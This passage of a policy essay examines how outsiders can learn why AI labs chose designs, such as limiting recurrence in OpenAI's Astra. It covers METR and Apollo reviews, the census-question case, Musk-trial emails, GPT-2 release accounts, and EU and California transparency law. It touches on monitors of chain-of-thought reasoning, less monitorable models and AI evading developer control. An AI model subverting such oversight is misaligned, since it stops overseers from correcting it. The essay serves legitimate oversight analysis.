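### Deeper access and its conditions

METR and Redwood Research got such access for three weeks in July and August 2026. They reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, which outsiders could not have discovered by testing a released model. METR published the review on October 22.

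Each organisation sent one researcher, who could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the examiners could not independently disclose what it had removed. Sato had been able to list the redactions after the GPT-5 review, so METR had gained access to code but lost some freedom to tell the public what was missing. The two organisations said they expected more transparency in future.

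Anthropic struck the opposite balance in the terms it announced on October 15, a week before the monitoring review appeared. Six METR employees now have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can object to a redaction in public. However, METR can't see model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information. It could therefore publish a critical finding about Anthropic's practices, but couldn't examine the design to check a claim like OpenAI's about recurrence.

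OpenAI announced new agreements with METR and three other organisations on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said assessors could receive source code, training data, technical documentation and time with researchers, depending on what each assessment needed. METR's first assignment is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assignment was narrower than METR had proposed.

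Apollo Research's assignment is closer to the rule about written reasoning. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms under which Apollo will use training data and records of interventions in training to assess whether training rewarded models for subverting oversight. If those records cover the graders, Apollo could check what OpenAI's software did, whereas METR had to rely on the company's answers. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This rule would especially limit what Apollo could publish about the reasons for a design choice, because an employee's memory of why a team rejected a design is hard to confirm without documents.

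Outside assessors can't read some of the most useful documents. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If engineers argued about readability while choosing an architecture, they may well have done so on Slack, where messages are dated. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

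Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has too much control over what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the objection is consistent with the published terms. Even generous access may not be enough without time to use it. When METR staff and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. Tracing the origins of a design decision could involve searching through years of messages and experiments.

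### The missing question about reasons

The published questions in METR's reviews of OpenAI models are about what OpenAI did in training, what the model can do, and whether OpenAI knows anything that would undermine METR's results. None of the published questions or answers covers why OpenAI chose a design, which alternatives it rejected, or what it gave up by rejecting them.

METR assesses danger, so it makes sense that its reviews did not examine developers' motives. A model that does most of its reasoning in hidden loops is equally hard to monitor whether its developers wanted to save money or had never thought about oversight. METR also had limited time with each model, and knowing the motives would not have changed its test results.

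A lab's reasons matter more when forecasting future risk. METR's review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max projected OpenAI's progress over the next six months, assuming no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or increase in computing power. Two labs that stop at the same number of loops for different reasons present the same risk today. But if someone finds a way to improve performance with 50 loops, a lab that stopped only because more loops didn't help has no reason not to use them. An examiner who knew why each lab had stopped could make a better forecast.

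The full checklist and the companies' individual reports are confidential, so METR may have asked about this privately. Even if it did, OpenAI would have been explaining its decision after making it, and METR has not reported seeing any record from before the decision.

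## What former employees and court records add

A court can order an organisation to hand over records that an outside examiner may never see, and former employees may describe what they saw. Lawsuits and former staff have revealed a lot about how OpenAI's leaders weighed openness, money and safety, but very little about why its engineers chose any particular design.

### The file on the census question

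In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court had a large internal file on how a government decision came about, which no outsider has had for an AI lab's design choice. In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. He said the Department of Justice had requested the question because it needed better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. States, cities and advocacy groups sued, and the government eventually agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record.

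The U.S. Department of Commerce (2019) attached the trial court's findings to its petition to the Supreme Court. They give this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early March 2017 | Within two weeks of his confirmation, Ross asks his policy director, Earl Comstock, why the census has no citizenship question |
| April 11, 2017 | Mark Neuman, an outside adviser, sends Comstock a court ruling on the Voting Rights Act, apparently the first sign of that rationale |
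| May 2, 2017 | Ross complains that nobody has acted on his "months old request", and Comstock proposes getting the Justice Department to ask for the question |
| September 8, 2017 | Comstock reports that officials at the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security have shown no interest in asking |
| September 18, 2017 | Ross speaks to the Attorney General, whose aide has already offered to do whatever Ross's department needs |
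| December 12, 2017 | The Justice Department sends its request, citing the Voting Rights Act |
| March 2018 | Ross tells Congress that the Justice Department initiated the request, and announces his decision |
| June 21, 2018 | Ross discloses in a new memo that he began considering the question soon after his appointment and that his staff asked the Justice Department whether it would request it |

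Comstock testified that he saw it as his job to "find the best rationale" and didn't need to know Ross's own rationale. The Supreme Court concluded that Ross had wanted the question from the time he took office, and that the Voting Rights Act had played an insignificant role. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the only reason Ross had given "seems to have been contrived". The Court sent the decision back to the department.

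The Court objected because Ross's only stated reason did not explain what he had done, not because he had other motives. Judges may not reject an official's stated reason just because the official also had unstated ones, and Roberts noted that politics, public relations and national security routinely influence policy. He also saw nothing improper in an official arriving with a preferred policy and asking lawyers to find a legal basis for it. By this standard, a lab that cites oversight is not being dishonest merely because it also wanted to save money, but it would be in Ross's position if its staff had discussed only money.

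The Court also held that Ross could reasonably have chosen to add the question on the evidence he had, but it rejected his stated reason for adding it. Likewise, a limit on recurrence could be good for oversight even if a lab made up its reason for adopting it.

A memo that predates a formal decision may still have been written after the choice was made. The trial court found that Ross had made up his mind well before the Justice Department's request. But the Voting Rights Act rationale surfaced almost a year before he formally announced his decision, so an outsider who saw only Neuman's email and the final memo would have concluded that the reason came first. The same could happen at a lab if engineers settled on an architecture in January, a colleague wrote a safety memo in March, and executives approved the design in May. An investigator has to find the earliest sign that somebody wanted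 the design and check whether anyone had given the reason by then.

With a file this large, the lack of any mention of a reason also becomes strong evidence. Suppose that 90% of officials with a genuine reason would mention it in their early emails, and 5% of the others would mention it anyway. Finding no mention lowers an investigator's confidence that the reason was genuine from 50% to about 10%. Now suppose that only 10% of labs with a prior safety reason would ever publish a memo about it, and that no other lab would. Finding no published memo lowers an outsider's confidence only to about 47%. (All these percentages are invented.)

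The Court was also struck that the Justice Department turned down the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways to provide the citizenship data. Officials who badly needed the data would presumably have wanted to hear them. Investigators could look for similar episodes at a lab. If managers had limited a technique to keep a model's reasoning readable, they should at least have been interested when a researcher offered a less burdensome way to do so.

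The full story might never have come out, because judges normally look beyond the official record only when there is strong evidence of bad faith. The department's first submission to the trial court largely matched Ross's public account, and his own memo of June 21 was the first concrete sign that the account was inaccurate. The Supreme Court thought the trial judge had ordered the wider search too early, although the internal documents later justified it. Three justices, led by Clarence Thomas, objected that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the stated reason.

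Even this record had gaps. No participant in an important September 2017 meeting seems to have kept the briefing book, and three testified that they couldn't remember the meeting. The judge let the government withhold a legal memo as privileged. Comstock had warned Ross that the issue would reach the Supreme Court and that they should prepare the record carefully, so officials may have written some of the documents for judges to read. A lab that expects lawsuits has the same incentive to write its documents with judges in mind.

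Ross never testified in the case because the Supreme Court had put his deposition on hold, so the Court reached its conclusion from the documents and other people's testimony. For OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning, by contrast, outsiders have Pachocki's recollections but no internal documents.

### The 2016 email and the Musk trial

Some of OpenAI's early emails are public because of its dispute with Elon Musk, a co-founder who later sued the company. The site Internal Tech Emails published one that Sutskever sent on January 2, 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, about an article on a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes vastly more capable in a very short time. He wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer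 to building AI, but that for the time being sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for recruitment.

In the email, Sutskever gave a safety reason for secrecy later and a practical reason for openness at the time. He wrote it seven years before OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture, so OpenAI did not invent the safety argument for secrecy in 2023. But when The Verge asked him about GPT-4, he ranked competition above safety as a reason for secrecy. A reason can therefore be sincere and long-held without being the main reason for a decision.

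The email also shows that a practice that looks principled from outside may have other motives. An observer in 2016 might have taken OpenAI's openness purely as a commitment to sharing the benefits of AI. In another of the emails OpenAI released, which fits the recruitment motive, the writer urged the company to achieve something significant within six to nine months so that talented people would take notice.

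Both sides in the dispute chose what to quote. In March 2024 OpenAI used Sutskever's email to argue that Musk had accepted a less open company, since he had answered "Yup". The quotation in the main text stops just before the words about recruitment. OpenAI marked the cut and gave a reference to the email, so it didn't conceal the rest, but the shortened version makes the founders' thinking look more high-minded. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of quoting out of context from the private journal of Greg Brockman, another co-founder, which Musk had obtained through the lawsuit. In the census case, by contrast, the two sides agreed on which internal documents belonged in the record.

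The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, argued that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. According to Fortune (2026), he asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to undo the company's for-profit structure. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that, after three weeks of evidence, the jury deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict on May 18 and dismissed his claims.

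Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* points out that the case ended before jurors could consider its merits. The verdict doesn't establish whether OpenAI's leaders kept their promises or what motivated them. A ruling on the merits probably wouldn't have explained any technical design either. Jurors would have decided whether the founders had misused Musk's donations and broken promises to him, and neither side needed to prove why engineers had picked an architecture or a training method. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) describes the trial as shedding light on the flaws and ambitions of the billionaires who steer AI.

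Most of the released emails are not very technical. The forum compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* opens with a May 2015 message in which Altman tells Musk that if somebody is going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In one of the few more technical messages, from February 2016, Sutskever argued that solving the problem of "concepts" would not be enough to produce AI. This was a view about the direction of research, years before OpenAI faced any of the design choices now in dispute.

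### Two accounts of GPT-2's release

OpenAI has also explained one of its decisions twice, six years apart, and a former employee who took part in the decision disputes the later explanation. The decision was how to release GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The dispute doesn't concern why OpenAI designed GPT-2 as a scaled-up version of its predecessor, with more than ten times as many parameters, but it is a useful example of how a company's account of its reasons can change.

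In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced that the company was withholding the full model and releasing a much smaller version, because people might use the full model maliciously, for example to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

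OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, gives a different view of the decision. OpenAI writes that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can, to arrive in a single sudden jump. It says that in that case developers would learn about safety by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and that it took this approach with GPT-2. It now expects gradual progress, with developers learning from each release how to make the next system safe.

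Both accounts give misuse as the reason for holding the model back. The later one adds a reason why OpenAI was so worried and suggests it worried too much. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that "none of" the decision rested on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, just as it now recommends.

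TechCrunch's *OpenAI's ex-policy lead criticizes the company for 'rewriting' its AI safety history* quotes him as conceding that an immediate release would probably have been fine, but arguing that this didn't make it responsible given what people knew in 2019. A fear that turned out to be exaggerated may still have been the real reason for a decision.

The 2019 announcement mostly supports Brundage. Its examples of misuse are all things that people could have done with GPT-2 itself, and its argument doesn't depend on how AGI arrives. However, OpenAI also quoted its charter's prediction that safety concerns would reduce its publishing in the future, and wrote that GPT-2 might be an early instance of this. When OpenAI released the full model later that year, it called the process a test case for developers of future powerful models. This resembles the practising for AGI that OpenAI described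 in 2025, although a company can practise for stronger systems without expecting them to arrive suddenly.

Brundage's version also differs slightly from the record. In February 2019, OpenAI did not mention releasing the model in steps. The term "staged release" first appears in its update that May, when, according to MIT Technology Review, the company revised its position. By the final release, OpenAI was calling this its "original staged release plan". The staff may have planned this from the start, or Brundage and OpenAI may both have later described the first decision in light of what followed.

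OpenAI seems to have reworded the 2025 account as well. In a passage in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company describes its old level of caution as "disproportionate". Brundage put the same word in quotation marks when he asked for evidence that the caution had been excessive. The current version uses "outsized" instead and says that OpenAI "initially" did not release the model. These small changes soften the claim Brundage was attacking, and a reader who sees only the current page would not know what he was answering.

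In 2019 some researchers suggested a third explanation, suspecting that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 as a publicity stunt. The decision did bring the company a lot of attention, and the announcement can't rule this explanation out, since a company seeking publicity would have given the same reason. But OpenAI's follow-up six months later suggests that its stated concern had some basis. It cited research in which people found the model's text convincing, and said that more than five groups had replicated GPT-2.

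OpenAI's revised story made its earlier caution look less justified, whereas companies are often suspected of adding a safety reason after a decision to look responsible. The revision supports a policy of releasing models and learning from their use. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be preparing justifications for actions that might not match its past safety standards. OpenAI's later account of o1, by contrast, gave safety more weight. Both later accounts fit the company's position at the time better than the earlier ones did, so outsiders should give the earliest version the most weight.

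### Why former staff say little about architecture

When Jan Leike resigned in 2024 as co-leader of the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future, more powerful AI, he said safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Half a dozen people familiar with the team said OpenAI never gave the team the 20% of computing power it had been promised. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at the company, said nearly half of the staff who focused on long-term risks had left. Fortune (2024) reported that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch.

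These claims are about budgets, staffing and schedules. They make it less likely that OpenAI would accept a large sacrifice for alignability, but they don't show why it made any particular choice. A company that rushes its testing could still limit recurrence for safety reasons, especially if the limit requires little sacrifice.

The only person who complains about design in Nolan's article is an outside critic, the psychologist Gary Marcus. He said OpenAI had done little to seriously consider more transparent technologies that might be safer but less profitable in the short term. He may be right about its products. But OpenAI published its experiments with weight-sparse models later the same year, so some of its researchers were probably already working on a more transparent design when he said this.

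Former employees are silent about architecture partly for legal reasons. AI lab employees normally sign confidentiality agreements that cover trade secrets, such as a closed model's design, and still bind them after they leave. A former employee can usually say that managers neglected safety, but may face a lawsuit for revealing how many times a model runs its layers or which alternative the engineers rejected.

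Until 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company. In May 2024, Vox reported that people who refused to sign this non-disparagement agreement, or broke it, could lose company shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision on shares and had not known about it. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise unless the company had made the same promise in return.

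This change made it safer to criticise OpenAI, but it didn't end the duty of confidentiality. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind accepted that limit even as they campaigned for more freedom to speak. In their June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they asked companies to let staff raise concerns about risk in public, as long as they protected trade secrets. Whistleblower statutes may cover some disclosures to the authorities, but an engineer who explains a design choice to the public still takes a legal risk.

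Outsiders can't infer much when no former employee has contradicted a lab's account of its architecture, because those who knew the account was false might have kept quiet anyway. People who do talk may insist on anonymity, as The Information's source on Astra did, which makes it hard to judge how much they knew. Christiano was able to explain in detail why he developed RLHF, largely because OpenAI had already published the method.

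Many former employees also don't know why their company chose a design. Brundage worked on policy and on preparing for AGI, so he was well placed to describe the release of GPT-2, but probably not a meeting about the number of layers in a later model. An engineer might know that extra loops had made training unstable without knowing that a safety researcher had raised another objection with an executive. The engineer and the researcher could then honestly give different reasons for the same decision.

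Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. Leike left in May 2024 and Brundage announced his departure that October, nearly two years before OpenAI released Astra. Brundage was still at the company when it released o1-preview, so he might have heard the arguments about hiding that model's reasoning. Neither man is likely to know first-hand how OpenAI chose Astra's architecture. Their accounts can still help an outsider judge the company's general habits, but those habits may have changed as its staff changed.

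Former employees have their own biases. People who resign over safety are more likely than their colleagues to think the company neglected it, and they may want later events to show that they were right to leave. Brundage was also defending his own work, since he is one of the seven people credited with writing the GPT-2 announcement. When he resigned, he planned to join or start a nonprofit for AI policy research and advocacy, where criticism of a former employer can attract attention. Current employees have the opposite incentives, because they may own shares in the company and need to get along with their managers. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* reports that Brundage found it hard to be impartial while working inside an organisation.

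Former employees' accounts are still useful evidence. Brundage praised most of OpenAI's 2025 post and objected mainly to its account of GPT-2, which makes his criticism more credible than a wholesale attack would be. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose money is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about a decision made on another team. Specific claims are the most useful because others can check them. OpenAI could refute the report about nine days of testing by publishing its test schedule, whereas a complaint about safety culture is much harder to prove or disprove. For a design choice, the most helpful detail from a former employee might be the date and title of a memo, which a court or an outside examiner could then ask to see.

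## Laws that ask developers for their design reasons

Regulators can demand documents, and one law, the European Union's AI Act, already requires AI developers to write down the reasons for a model's design. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most powerful models, cover how a developer manages catastrophic risks and don't require it to explain an architecture. If OpenAI limited recurrence in Astra, which it released in September 2026, only the European law would have required it to record why, and only officials could have asked to see the explanation.

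### The rationale in the EU's technical file

Since August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has applied rules to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. *Article 53* requires a company that offers such a model to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which include the architecture, the number of parameters, and the "key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" for both the model and its training.

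This wording seems to cover the reported limit on recurrence, since OpenAI would struggle to argue that the number of loops isn't a key choice. A rule against grading the chain of thought is a choice about training, so it probably counts too. The decision to hide o1's reasoning is a harder case because it concerned the product more than the model. OpenAI also released o1 in 2024, and companies have until August 2027 to document models they were already selling when the rules began.

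However, a developer can give a rationale without saying which alternatives it rejected, what it lost by rejecting them, or when it first thought of the reason. Annex IV of the same law covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Its wording on design choices is nearly the same, but it also requires developers to describe decisions about possible trade-offs in the technical solutions they adopt to comply with the Act. Annex XI has no such requirement, and the rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

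The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these requirements into a form. IBF Solutions' copy of the form, *Model Documentation Form*, recommends 20 words for the architecture and gives "a transformer architecture" as an example. The next entry, in the version published by the compliance company Dastra, calls for a general description of the main design specifications, with the rationale and assumptions, to provide "basic insight into how the model was designed". A later entry covers how and why the developer made its key training choices, with a suggested length of 200 words.

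Twenty words would be enough for OpenAI to say whether Astra loops. It could write, for example, "a transformer with mixture-of-experts layers, some of which the model runs more than once for each token". But it could also write "a transformer that accepts text and images and produces text", which would fit the form's example just as well without showing whether Astra loops.

Developers could explain their reasons in very different levels of detail. A careful developer could say in a short paragraph that it tested two, four and eight loops, that performance was still rising at four, and that it stopped at two because a monitor caught fewer problems beyond that. Another could write that it balanced performance, efficiency and safety, which is true of almost any model. An official would learn the reason for the design only from the first answer, but it's unclear whether the second would break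 the law.

Companies that sign the Code promise to have the form ready when they put a model on the market. The completed form, like a system card, therefore dates from after the design decision. The AI Act requires an earlier notice, within two weeks of a developer knowing that a model will pass a computing-power threshold, but that notice doesn't have to include design reasons.

The form is still useful because signatories must keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. OpenAI's public explanations for withholding GPT-2 and for hiding o1's reasoning both changed over time. If a company revised the reasons in its European file, an official could compare the versions and ask what had happened between them. Signatories must also keep the file up to date, so a developer that had written that its graders never saw the chain of thought would have to correct the entry if it discovered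 that some had seen it by accident.

### What officials, customers and the public receive

Developers normally send out the technical file only when asked. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that they must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. National authorities can also request it. According to DAC Beachcroft's *The EU AI Act and General Purpose AI Models*, signatories of the Code must publish contact details so that the AI Office and business customers know where to send requests.

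Customers that build products on a model are entitled to a shorter set of facts, which the European Union lists in *Annex XII*. The list includes the architecture and the number of parameters but no design reasons. A European company that uses Astra in its own software could ask OpenAI about the model's architecture and might receive the 20-word description, but it could not insist on knowing why OpenAI chose that architecture. OpenAI could also try to withhold details as trade secrets, since the Act protects confidential business information.

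The public gets much less. Article 53 requires every developer to publish only one document about how a model was made, a summary of the content used to train it. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* describes this summary. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing more of their documentation, but doesn't require it.

For the most powerful models, signatories also prepare a Model Report on safety, which, unlike the technical file, they must send to the AI Office without being asked. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the report is due by the time the model enters the market and covers evaluations, safeguards and the findings of external evaluators. It must also include five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge some of the work themselves.

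Of these rules, the Model Report requirement may be the most relevant to the dispute about Astra. The report must describe, at a high level, the model's architecture and how the model differs from the developer's earlier ones. Under the Code, developers should also tell the AI Office about changes that affect risk across the industry, such as new architectures that greatly improve efficiency or capability, or a chain of thought that is less legible to people. OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, so it had good reason to discuss this in its Model Report.

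The report must also give the developer's reasons for releasing the model, including why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The developer could justify this by showing that a monitor still catches nearly all serious misbehaviour, without explaining why the model has that architecture. A company that limited loops to save memory could submit the same justification as one that limited them for oversight.

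TNW argues that the Code sets a deadline and names a recipient for the monitorability results that the 2025 joint paper requested. This is right, and it is an improvement on voluntary system cards, which a lab can shorten whenever it likes. But only one office receives the full report. Signatories publish a summary only when it's needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information first.

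OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. When the Code opened for signature in 2025, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey Article 53, but it can choose another way to show that it does. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* notes that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

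According to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these duties do not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A lab could therefore experiment with a heavily looped model for months before it had to document the design. Critics of Astra worried about this kind of next step.

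### Enforcement in Europe since August 2026

For its first year, the duty to document design choices was only weakly enforceable. According to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office could begin enforcing the rules in August 2026 for new models and in August 2027 for older ones. Astra came out a month after enforcement could begin for new models.

The AI Office can now demand the technical file and any further information it needs to check compliance. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. That would let it confirm whether Astra loops and how many times, which no outsider can do by testing the model's answers. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include supplying misleading information.

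These powers are much better suited to checking the description of a design than the motive for it. Source code shows the number of loops, but probably not the reason for it. To investigate the reason, officials would have to request the company's internal messages and experimental results and argue that they needed them to judge whether the rationale in the file was accurate.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), leaves Article 53, Annex XI and the fines for model developers unchanged. It removes the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice through an implementing act, and instead requires the Commission to publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

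The amendments also give the AI Office stronger powers over AI *systems* that a company builds on its own model, which would include ChatGPT running on Astra. Officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order it to preserve documents. These powers resemble what the judge in the census case could draw on, and a preservation order could stop useful messages from disappearing. But they enforce the rules for systems, and the duty to explain design choices is in the rules for models, so it is uncertain whether officials could use an inspection to find out why OpenAI limited recurrence. The engineers' records may also be in San Francisco rather than the EU.

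### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. It places its main duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model evading the control of its developer or user. The framework must cover ten topics, from security to the use of outside evaluators, but architecture isn't one of them. The closest topic is the risk that a model the company uses internally will get around oversight. A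 lab might describe there how it monitors written reasoning, but it would not have to explain why it had built a model whose reasoning people can still read.

A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and a large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments. SB 53 lets a developer include all this in a system card, so a card with as little information about architecture as Astra's would meet the requirement.

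SB 53 does require an explanation in one situation, when a large developer makes a material change to its framework. The developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also comply with the framework while it is in force. If a lab wrote a limit on recurrence into its framework, it would have to keep to the limit or publicly justify relaxing it. That justification would be useful evidence of motive, because safety and commercial advantage would probably have begun to conflict by then. But a lab is free to leave such limits out. OpenAI made its promise not to let monitorability fall below an unspecified limit in Astra's system card, which is a separate document from its framework.

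Developers can redact what they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years. The description is better than an unexplained gap, but the retention rule covers only information that was in one of the required documents. It usually wouldn't cover an internal memo comparing two architectures, so a company could delete the memo without breaking this rule.

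### Whether a false reason would break the California law

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have followed their framework. The ban applies outside the required reports too, so it could cover a blog post, an interview or a message on X.

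Suppose a lab announces that it limited recurrence to prevent its model from escaping human control. In reality, its engineers chose the number of loops to save money, and nobody mentioned oversight until the launch. California's attorney general would have to get over several obstacles to win a case:

- *Subject.* The statement has to concern catastrophic risk. A claim about preventing loss of control probably does. "We wanted to keep the reasoning legible", which is closer to what OpenAI researchers reportedly said, may be too general.
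- *Materiality.* The company would argue that the limit exists and works, so a false account of its motive changes nothing about the danger. The attorney general could reply that the motive affects whether the company will keep the limit.
- *Good faith.* The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely misremembers why a team chose a design might be protected.
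- *Proof.* Somebody has to find records or witnesses that show what the real reason was.

A false description of a model would be much easier to prosecute than a false statement of motive. If a lab said its model ran two loops when it ran 20, the attorney general could prove the falsehood from the code, and it would bear directly on how well people can oversee the model.

The good-faith exception would also matter for mistaken statements about training. Anthropic seems to have acted in good faith when it understated how often graders had seen Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning. It is more debatable whether the statement was reasonable, since Redwood Research thinks a little checking would have revealed the larger error. Even if the statement was unreasonable, Anthropic could argue that the mistake wasn't material, because the company didn't rely much on readable reasoning to manage catastrophic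 risk.

Legislators weakened this part of the bill before passing it. They added the good-faith exception and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final limit is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. The penalty applies only to large developers, and for the smallest of these, with just over $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 0.2% of that revenue.

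An earlier version would also have required annual audits by independent firms from 2030, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The final law does not require them. The auditors would have checked whether a company followed its own safety protocol, so they would have examined a design choice only if the protocol covered it.

In the LessWrong discussion *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one contributor objects that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The objection is fairly weak for the required reports, since a large developer can't lawfully leave out its risk assessments. It is stronger for design reasons, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to give them. A lawyer could sensibly advise a lab to say nothing about why it limited recurrence, and outsiders would then lose even an unverified explanation. The exception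 for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces the legal risk for honest companies that explain their choices, but saying nothing is still safer for them.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" for a protected report, or from using a contract to prevent one. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that earlier versions of the bill applied to employees more broadly.

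The report must go to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's transparency rules. Those rules include the ban on false statements, so a false account of a design could count as a violation, but only if it met the ban's conditions.

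A safety researcher might know that a lab's published reason for limiting loops is untrue. If SB 53 covers the researcher's job and the researcher reasonably believes that the statement misleads people about catastrophic risk, the law protects a report to the attorney general but not a call to a newspaper. It may not cover an engineer who chose the number of loops but has no responsibility for safety incidents. SB 53 leaves intact California's general whistleblower law, which protects other employees who report violations to the authorities.

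Large developers also have to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These protections are substantial, but their value to outsiders is limited because California exempts the reports from its public records law. From 2027 the attorney general will publish only anonymised totals and summaries, which are unlikely to reveal why a particular lab chose an architecture.

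The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects current and former workers and, in limited circumstances, people who make information public. That could help someone who knew the rationale in a company's technical file was false. But many people who design frontier models work in California, and it's much less clear that the directive would help them if their employer sued them there.

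### New York and the federal testing framework

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply when OpenAI released Astra. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. According to Davis Polk, its heaviest duties, like those in California's SB 53, fall on large frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Hochul objected that the original version would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", and that the amendments then brought it into line with SB 53.

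The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's redaction rule, ban on false statements and list of contents for the transparency report. A false design reason would therefore raise the same problems in court. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state, but it covers their owners, addresses and contacts.

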